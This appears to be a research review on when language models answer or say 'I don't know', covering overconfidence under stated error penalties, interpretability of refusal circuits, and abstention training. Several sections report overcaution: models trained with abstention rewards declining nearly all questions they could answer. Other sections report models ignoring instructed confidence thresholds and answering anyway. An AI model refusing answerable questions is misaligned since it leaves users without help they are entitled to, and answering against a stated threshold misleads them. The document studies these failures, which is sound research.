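
which is negative exactly when p is below the threshold. So when the models had instructions to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, fewer than 90% of their answers were right. The scores also limit how much fewer. At a penalty of 9, p equals 0.9 plus the score divided by 10n, and n cannot exceed 1. Opus can therefore have been right on at most 80% of the questions it answered, and Gemini on at most 75%.

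A model that estimated its chances correctly and followed the instruction would almost never score below zero over thousands of questions, so the four models must have failed at one or both of these steps. Kalai and colleagues call the result strong overconfidence, which is fair as a description of behaviour, since answering under such an instruction implies at least 90% confidence. But a model might also judge its chances well and then disregard the threshold. Poor estimates call for better calibration, while disregarding the threshold calls for better use of the estimates the model already has.

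### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In the last phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues looked at how an older model, GPT-4o, combined its confidence with a stated threshold. They told it to answer a multiple-choice question only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to abstain by choosing an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They raised T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o clearly used both the threshold and its confidence, since it abstained more as T rose and more on questions where its internal probability, corrected for miscalibration, was low.

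However, GPT-4o did not combine them as instructed. When its corrected probability was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. This is too much caution, the opposite of what the four newer models showed on SimpleQA. The offer of expert advice may have made abstaining more attractive than a bare "I don't know" would have. Wording did matter for Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% until the researchers rephrased the prompt.

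Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points for models that included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. At a penalty of 100, answering is better than abstaining only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

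The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding each answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this improved GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. On this test, the models' stated confidence was also far too high, so none of the ten reached a score of zero even with the rule enforced. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 points.

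Moon's main experiments used twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the same instruction as in the *Nature* article. In one test, Moon tried to isolate the second fault by showing each model its own answer, telling it the probability that the answer was right, stating the threshold and asking whether to answer or abstain. A model told "80%" should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On an index where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. The models barely used the threshold even though they did not have to estimate the probability themselves. The test does not isolate the fault completely, because some models also gave weight to their own opinion of the answer.

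Small changes of wording had much larger effects. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it. A sentence allowing the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55% abstention. One version of OLMo 3 made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, for example declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one.

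The mention of abstaining alone raised one model's abstention from 20% to 91%, which a tester could mistake for a response to the stakes. Methods that announce rewards and penalties may also get their effect from mentioning abstention. *I-CALM* (2026) tells models the payoffs, asks them to state their confidence, and advises them to be truthful and humble. It reports fewer false answers among those the models chose to give. According to Moon's summary, the method depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Moon interprets this to mean that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

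Moon's findings may not apply to the strongest models. The four models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the stated penalty, though too weakly. Two somewhat larger models in Moon's study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the index, but they hardly changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers. Open rubrics can therefore show whether a model adapts to the stakes if the tester varies the threshold and reports both which questions the model answers and how often it abstains.

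### Enforcing the threshold from outside

If a model does not follow the threshold, a developer can train it with penalties or use a separate program, such as the consistency check, to decide which answers to show. On plain questions at a penalty of 3, the check would give Gemini a score of about 0.34 and GPT-5 about zero, compared with −0.05 and −0.31 when they were only given the threshold. Grok would also do slightly better with the check, and Opus slightly worse. But the check's strictness is fixed, so at a penalty of 9 all four models would score below zero on plain questions.

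Moon tested a filter with an adjustable threshold. The model judges whether its own answer is true, which gives a probability. A program then uses earlier answers already marked right or wrong to convert that probability into a realistic chance of being right. The user sees the answer only if that chance exceeds the threshold. The filter let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It did clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 50%, but the differences at 75% and 90% were small or uncertain.

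The conversion depends on marked answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the filter let through 29% of answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than always abstaining. With an outside filter, a stricter threshold never lets through more answers, but the answers it does let through can still be wrong too often.

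### What a stated penalty leaves out

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. A model could learn to abstain well when the prompt states a threshold and still guess when a user asks a question without one. A developer could put a threshold in the system prompt, but would have to choose one number for all users.

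The harm an error does varies with the question. Making up a meaning for an acronym does less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed tests with penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, though they admit that such harms are difficult to assess. An open rubric states the penalty, so the model doesn't have to judge the seriousness itself.

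Grading is also a problem. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those on which it lacks confidence. This standard gives no credit for hedging, so a wrong "Probably 1962" is penalized as much as a wrong "1962", although the first warns the reader. Kalai and colleagues point out that grading stated confidence instead would not solve this, because a model that gave only wrong answers and rated each at 0% would be perfectly calibrated. Even counting abstentions can be hard. In three of Moon's four model families, almost none of the replies that the main grader counted as abstentions had an explicit abstention in the first sentence.

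The check is also slower and more expensive, since it needs two answers and a judgement where an ordinary reply needs one call to the model. The whole experiment, including grading, cost $2,779, or under two cents for each of roughly 173,000 answers. But a company that serves millions of users would pay about three times as much for every question it checked as for an ordinary reply.

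## Inside the model: how a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

A model's answers can show that it guesses when it should decline, but they don't show what inside the model causes this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, decides whether to answer or decline. Anthropic's current models are several generations newer, but researchers still cite the paper to explain why models make up facts about some people and decline to answer about others.

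A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside the network that tends to appear when the text involves a particular idea, such as basketball or Texas. The network processes text in successive steps called *layers*, and an active feature can raise or lower the activity of features in later layers. A *circuit* is a group of features connected in this way that produces some behaviour. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

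To find such features, the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million features to imitate part of Haiku's processing, then traced the connections between them. The result is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they tested by changing the activity of features in Haiku itself and checking whether its answers changed as predicted.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Haiku does not know the name Michael Batkin. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The tracing suggests that the apology comes about in three steps:

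1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Features related to sports push Haiku to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

Declining is therefore the default in a chat, and something has to switch it off before Haiku can answer. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

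When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku hallucinated, naming a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the same features during the question about Jordan sometimes produced something close to an over-abstention, with replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

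However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name without the fact

The circuit can also fail without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, it said it could not confidently name one.

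Haiku apparently did not have the fact in either case, but it recognised Karpathy's name. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. For the question about Batson, these features were inactive, and activating them made Haiku invent an answer. Once the default of declining is off, Haiku still has to write something, and a famous paper in Karpathy's field is a plausible guess.

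These examples show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it causes hallucinations. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

### Does the model normally use these features?

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features in smaller open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, a "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and an "unknown" feature for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strongly activating the "unknown" feature made the chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and blocking it made the model decline far fewer.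 The "known" feature had only a slight effect on how often the model declined.

The researchers had found these features in the pretrained model. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal for familiarity and post-training connects it to declining to answer.

However, an artificially strong signal may affect a model in ways that its ordinary activity does not. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the same two Gemma features at levels that occur naturally. The researchers took the "unknown" feature's level from a question about an unknown subject and copied it into a matching question about a known one. If the feature controlled the decision, Gemma should have declined the second question about as often as the first. Copying the level reproduced only a small fraction of the difference in how often Gemma declined the two questions. A similar test on a direction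 that controls refusals did show an effect, so the method could detect one.

This weakens the case for a single switch but does not rule out a role for familiarity. Che and Li also tested a broader pattern, the average difference in activity between known and unknown subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding that pattern reproduced much of the effect, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. The results for Gemma were roughly the reverse. Familiarity probably affects the decision through many overlapping signals, and the published features are only some of them.

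### The commit-abstain circuit

An unfamiliar name is only one reason for a model to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on a mix of answerable questions and questions that could not be answered from the information available. Some of the unanswerable questions had no established answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and others had a necessary document removed.

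They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first word. They listed 17 words that often begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and used the model's scores for possible next words to calculate

margin = highest score of any other word − highest score of a listed word.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had useful information about which was which. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

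To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave each promising component of the network a dial that ran from 0 (off) to 1 (on). The components were *attention heads*, which move information between words, and the blocks that process information at each word. Training adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The researchers then pushed all the dials towards "on" in one run and towards "off" in another. Components that stayed on despite the push towards "off" became the "commitment-promoting" group, and those that stayed off despite the push towards "on" became the "abstention-promoting" group. Together, the two groups made up 2% to 12% of each model's components.

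In these models, support for answering usually builds first, growing through about 80% of the layers whether or not the model ends up abstaining. Support for abstaining appears late and is often too weak to stop the model from answering.

The researchers tested the two groups by multiplying their output. The table shows averages over the ten models with outputs tripled. The last row is for a small separate classifier that uses the circuit's activity to determine whether the model should answer. The d′ column measures how well each system distinguishes the two kinds of question. Its values and the classifier's 24.5% are calculated from the paper's averages.

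| Condition | Answers an unanswerable question | Declines an answerable question | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Commitment group tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% | 1.0 |
| Abstention group tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% | 1.1 |
| Classifier reading the circuit | 24.5% | 12.7% | 1.8 |

Strengthening either group moved the threshold, reducing one fault and increasing the other with almost no change in d′. The classifier reduced both faults. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models and 69.4% for a similar classifier that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit. So the network contains information about whether to answer that it does not fully use in its final decision.

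The second column of results includes some sensible refusals as well as over-abstentions, because a question counts as answerable if its answer exists or appears in the passage, even if the model would have answered it incorrectly.

The names of the two groups also imply more than the method shows. The dials sorted components by whether they helped to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, not by whether they pushed the model towards answering or declining. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment group, 31.7% of all decisions switched from declining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. If the group simply promoted answering, removing it would have had the opposite effect. Removing it also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for random components, so this group seems to carry much of the models' ability to tell the two kinds of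 question apart.

The researchers also multiplied the outputs by up to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment group this much eliminated nearly all refusals of answerable questions, while amplifying the abstention group left many false answers in place. They infer that the push towards abstention is inherently weaker. But outputs never reach such extreme levels in ordinary use, so Che and Li's objection applies especially strongly here.

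### Is the default to decline or to answer?

The two accounts describe opposite defaults. Haiku tended to decline until a familiar name suppressed that default, whereas the ten open models tended to answer until a late signal corrected them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the known-entity features, and most of their questions were not about unfamiliar names. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that ambiguous questions have a separate signal, concentrated in very few neurons, so models may abstain through different mechanisms for different reasons.

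The newer study therefore supports the idea that pushes towards answering and declining compete inside a model, but not that every chat model declines by default. The default may depend on post-training. Bielik, a family of Polish chat models, almost never declines. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to describe athletes who were famous, obscure or invented. The models' internal activity separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but this signal hardly affected whether they answered. Only two of their 2,520 answers were refusals, and one was a hedge.

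### How one mechanism can produce both faults

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why adjusting such a circuit can't remove both faults. Suppose every question starts with a push of 5 towards declining, and a familiar name reduces that push by the amount of its familiarity. The model answers if the name's familiarity is at least 5.

| Question | Familiarity of the name | Does the model have the fact? | Result |
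|---|---|---|---|
| Sport of a basketball star | 9 | Yes | Right answer |
| Title of a paper by a famous researcher | 6 | No | Confident error |
| Birthplace of a minor poet | 4 | Yes | Over-abstention |
| Sport of a stranger | 0 | No | Correct abstention |

If the developer lowers the familiarity needed for suppression to 3, the model gives the poet's birthplace but still invents the researcher's paper. If the developer raises it to 7, the model stops inventing the paper but still withholds the birthplace. No setting gets both questions right, because the researcher's name is more familiar but the model has only the fact about the poet. The model needs a signal of whether it has the fact, which training it only to abstain more often would not supply.

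Models may have a signal of that kind. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was active before the answer began and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was most active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

The Bielik models show that a model can recognise a name without reliably knowing facts about the person. Even the smallest model recognised famous athletes, but it did not describe any of the 42 correctly in all five attempts. The largest did so for 19. When harmless omissions were allowed, these counts rose to 6 and 33. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The activity measures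 separated famous names from invented ones well, but they were much less reliable at predicting which descriptions of famous athletes would be wrong.

Newer models also misjudge which names they know. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know 5.1% of a set of invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%. When a name closely resembled a public figure's, the three models took it for the public figure's in 66.0%, 79.2% and 95.3% of cases, respectively. This helps if the user mistyped the name, but if the user meant someone else, the model may answer confidently about the wrong person. These figures describe behaviour, so they do not show whether newer models use anything like Haiku's circuit.

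Whether a model makes up an answer depends on the kind of fact requested as well as the name. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented people, places and things, with 200 questions for each of 15 kinds of fact. The models were more likely to make up an answer when a simple linear formula could roughly convert the model's representation of a subject into that of the answer. The formula works well for the country of a landmark and less well for the head of a company. The correlation between how well it worked and how often a model made up an answer ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Perhaps a model can easily produce "United States" for any landmark but has no similarly easy answer for the head of an unknown firm. The study did not test this explanation by intervening in the models, but a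 circuit that responded only to names would not produce such differences.

Models sometimes give wrong answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes these errors, where the model can answer correctly if the question is repeated or reworded, from those where it lacks the fact. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes examples, including one about the 1968 Nobel Prize, in which late layers suppressed the right answer and the model gave a wrong one with a probability of at least 97%. The name was familiar and answering was reasonable, so a better switch for "I don't know" would not fix the underlying fault.

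### Larger models and longer reasoning

The commit-abstain results extend somewhat beyond small models. The classifier improved the decisions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B by an average of 6.3 percentage points on two sets of questions that were not in its training data. These models are much less capable than the leading ones, and the study mainly measured the decision before the first word of the reply. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and it can detect a gap in its knowledge along the way.

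Circuits are harder to trace through that much text. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that understanding one took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words. Reasoning may not correct a bad initial decision either. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about their physical surroundings, including some they should have declined to answer. When asked to reason first, a model with 2 billion parameters became slightly better at abstaining, but models with 8 to 32 billion became worse.

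## Training models to abstain: why refusals can spread too far

The classifier that read the commit-abstain circuit made better decisions than the models. Developers can try to close this gap by training the model to abstain, but this training often makes the model decline questions it could have answered, in some experiments nearly all of them.

The starting point for training models to abstain is R-Tuning, a supervised fine-tuning method from 2024. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such methods work. The developer asks the model the training questions, marks those it cannot answer, and fine-tunes it to respond to them with "I don't know". The labels reflect only what the model could answer when the developer collected them. If later training teaches it new facts, training on the old labels will teach it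 to decline questions it can now answer.

A few well-chosen training examples can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers in 2.5% of a fine-tuning set with abstentions and left the questions unchanged. Four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters then abstained more often on questions with no known answer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect than rewriting those estimated to influence abstention strongly.

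### When abstaining pays

Newer methods use reinforcement learning to reward abstention directly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, applied this to a search agent, a language model that looks things up before it answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a tool for searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and asked it questions that required facts from several articles. The agent could end with a short answer or "not enough information".

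A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r. The expected score for answering is the agent's probability of being right, so r is the threshold for answering, as in the open rubrics. At r = 0.05, the agent should abstain only when it is less than 5% likely to be right, which should barely change how often it answers.

The researchers tested this by running reinforcement learning on both the ordinary chat model and a version first fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table gives averages over three sets of questions, and a dash marks a setting with no reported result.

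| Reward for abstaining | Chat model: right | Chat model: abstained | Fine-tuned first: right | Fine-tuned first: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.4 | – | – | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| 0.6 | – | – | 43.8% | 42.1% |
| 0.8 | – | – | 42.6% | 44.1% |

Without the fine-tuning, a reward of 0.05 was enough to make the agent abstain on practically everything.

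### Why a small reward can take over

The likely cause is the way GRPO, the training method, compares attempts. The agent tried each question 16 times, and GRPO scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 15 attempts end in wrong answers, with a reward of 0, and one ends in an abstention, with a reward of 0.05. The group average is about 0.003 and the standard deviation about 0.012, so the abstention has an advantage of about 3.9. The advantage would be the same if the reward for abstaining were 0.5, or if the one attempt were a right answer with a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. So when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, training always favors abstaining, and a small reward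 reinforces it as strongly as a large one.

Once abstentions dominate, a typical group has 15 abstentions and one answer. That answer's advantage is +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, so answering becomes more common only if the agent is right more than half the time. The developer asked for a threshold of 5%, but the training applies one of 50%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* for an equivalent scoring method that uses penalties. They show that any penalty for errors turns into a penalty of 1 when answers are rare.

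This would explain the jump between the first two rows of the table. When the reward for abstaining is exactly zero, a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so the agent learns only from right answers. At 0.05, wrong answers discourage answering as strongly as right ones encourage it, and the agent was probably right less than half the time when training began.

The account omits that the researchers also rewarded good citations and had removed questions that the model failed in every trial attempt, so the model had answered each remaining question correctly at least once. All 16 attempts in a group can still fail by chance. If the agent is right 10% of the time, this happens in about 19% of groups.

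The fine-tuned agent did not collapse, perhaps because it already answered 53% of the test questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so most groups would have contained a right answer. It also responded weakly to the reward. With the reward set to 0.8, it should have answered only when it was more than 80% likely to be right, but only 75% of its answers were right.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried to teach abstention through the choice of training data. In supervised fine-tuning, raising the share of examples that ended in an abstention hardly changed how often the agent abstained. With shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, it abstained on 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, respectively.

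Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning had opposite results for the two starting points. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, the agent trained from the chat model abstained on 52.2% of the test questions. Compared with the run in which 20% were unanswerable, it gave 12 fewer right answers and 11 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 14 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so the extra abstentions caught errors only slightly better than chance. The agent that began with fine-tuning was largely unaffected by the unanswerable questions and abstained on at most 1.8% of the test questions. It had never abstained in testing before reinforcement learning, which cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces.

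### How abstention spreads to questions the model can answer

A collapse also requires the model to stop answering questions it does well on. Che and colleagues trace this to shared parameters. In one of their simulated mixtures, the model would be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5, so answering gains 0.45 points on average for an easy question and loses 3.4 for a hard one. If training could adjust each question separately, the model would learn to answer the easy half and decline the rest. But many of a network's parameters affect both halves, and answering loses about 1.5 points per question across the whole mixture. Training therefore pushes those shared parameters towards abstaining, even on easy questions.

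Recovery is slow for a mathematical reason. Let a be the probability that the model answers. The push from the reward is proportional to

a(1 − a) × (average gain from answering).

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so the reward's push becomes about 250 times weaker. Che and colleagues show that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model contains the same factor, so its pull back toward that model weakens too.

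They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so nearly all these abstentions were over-abstentions. In a control that removed only the influence of rewards on the harder questions, the median stayed at 100%. These runs did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so abstention can spread without that step.

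In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen questions so that answering them all would lose points, as the theory requires. The models declined to answer by choosing a designated first word. A developer whose model can answer most of its training questions may never see a collapse.

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is

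2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies a threshold to the confidence only when people use the model. The term 2Y closes the loophole that Kalai and colleagues noted, in which a model gives only wrong answers and rates each at 0%. In three runs with the smaller model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy also rose. The confidence came from a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity, so the runs do not show that a model can learn to state it in words.

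### A different reward for each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues keep abstention in training but adapt its reward to the question. They measure the share p of attempts that an ordinary version of the agent gets right, counting it as at least 5%, and set

r = 1 − p^γ.

The exponent γ, called "courage", lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the reward for abstaining is 0.2 on a question the agent gets right 80% of the time and 0.9 on one it gets right 10% of the time. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the agent's chance of success is above 50%. When γ is 0.2, the rewards for abstaining on those questions fall to about 0.04 and 0.37, and the threshold for answering falls to about 25%.

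The method also counteracts a collapse directly, by comparing the share of abstentions in each batch with the share expected from the success rates and adjusting the reward for abstaining. The reward rises if the agent abstains too little and falls if it abstains too much, and it can fall as low as −1.

When training started from the fine-tuned model, raising the abstention reward γ from 0 to 0.2 reduced right answers from 55.2% to 52.9% of all questions and wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The method also prevented the collapse when training started from the chat model. The resulting agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%. Training from the chat model was less successful with γ at 1. The agent abstained on 36% of questions, but only 47.5% of its answers were right, compared with 50.0% when abstaining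 earned nothing. Rewarding abstention so strongly seems to have interfered with learning to search.

The researchers call a γ of 0.2 the best setting because it maximises the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. An additional answer raises that mean only if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Here that threshold is about 29%, equivalent to a penalty of about 0.4 for an error. Someone who weighs errors and right answers equally would prefer a γ of 1, which gives a net score of 30 instead of 25.

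The experiments cover one model of modest size. The researchers also note that because abstaining earns more reward where the model is weak, the method may make the model decline more questions about minority cultures or in less widely used languages.

### Abstaining and explaining what is missing

Saying only "I don't know" does little to help the user. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and then identify the missing information. One of their example questions asks for the value of x² + y without defining y, so a good reply would identify y as missing.

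After supervised fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. The model received a point for the correct format, in addition to the following rewards.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if it also says correctly what is missing |

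On an answerable question, an abstention scores worse than a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the question as answerable but doesn't know the answer scores better by guessing. The training therefore teaches the model to notice gaps in the question rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

The next table shows the results of the researchers' own test. The d′ column is calculated from their figures, with every abstention on an answerable question counted as a false alarm, as in the table for the commit-abstain circuit.

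| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −0.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.9 |
| Trained with them, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 1.3 |

Abstain-R1 also correctly explained what was missing from 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Liang and colleagues write that it preserved performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. A comparison with a model given the same training without unanswerable questions is a better estimate of how much learning to abstain reduced performance. Per hundred answerable questions, Abstain-R1 gave 10 fewer right answers than that model and abstained on 20 more.

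The penalty for needless abstention mostly moved the threshold. It reduced abstentions on both answerable and unanswerable questions without changing d′, the measure of discrimination between them. The rest of the training did improve discrimination, but the test was partly familiar because it came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples. On Abstain-QA, which was outside the training data, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

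### Comparing models at equal answer rates

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives false answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives correct answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use this example to show that neither the false-answer rate nor the correct-answer rate is enough to tell which model is better at knowing when to abstain. If the second model answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, it might also be right 99% of the time. A fair comparison therefore counts each model's errors at the same answer rate.

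The adaptive reward for search agents has a smaller apparent advantage in this test. The table compares it with fixed rewards at similar answer rates, with all training starting from the fine-tuned model.

| Reward for abstaining | Questions answered | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 76% | 64.9% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.25 | 78% | 66.4% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 66% | 70.8% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.5 | 69% | 69.9% |
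| Fixed at 0.6 | 58% | 75.0% |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 62% | 73.8% |

After allowing for the remaining differences in answer rate, the adaptive reward is ahead by only about a point in these pairs, which could be noise. It may do somewhat better at the researchers' preferred setting, which has no close match. Its main benefit is that it prevents a collapse when training starts from the chat model.

### Leaving the decision to a separate confidence estimate

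A developer can only compare models this way if their answer rates can vary, and abstention training tends to hold them nearly constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained three open models with TruthRL, a method that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen reward for abstaining. They set that reward to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should raise the confidence needed to answer from 25% to 50% and then 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions at the three settings. Sometimes the answer rate even rose with the reward for abstaining. This is roughly what one would expect if the size of the reward has no effect on training, as in Che and colleagues' analysis.

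Zhang, Wang and colleagues then asked why TruthRL makes fewer errors than the same starting model with an external filter when both answer the same share of questions. A method can make fewer errors by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a filter withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong. That leaves 15 errors among 70 answers, or 21%. If training also corrects four more of those answers than it makes wrong, 11 errors remain, or 16%, even though the choice of which answers to withhold is no better.

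TruthRL was no better than a strong filter at choosing what to withhold. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the starting model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for the strong filter, which sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings varied, and 59.5% for a weaker filter based on the probability of the answer's words. TruthRL's lead over the strong filter therefore came from better answers.

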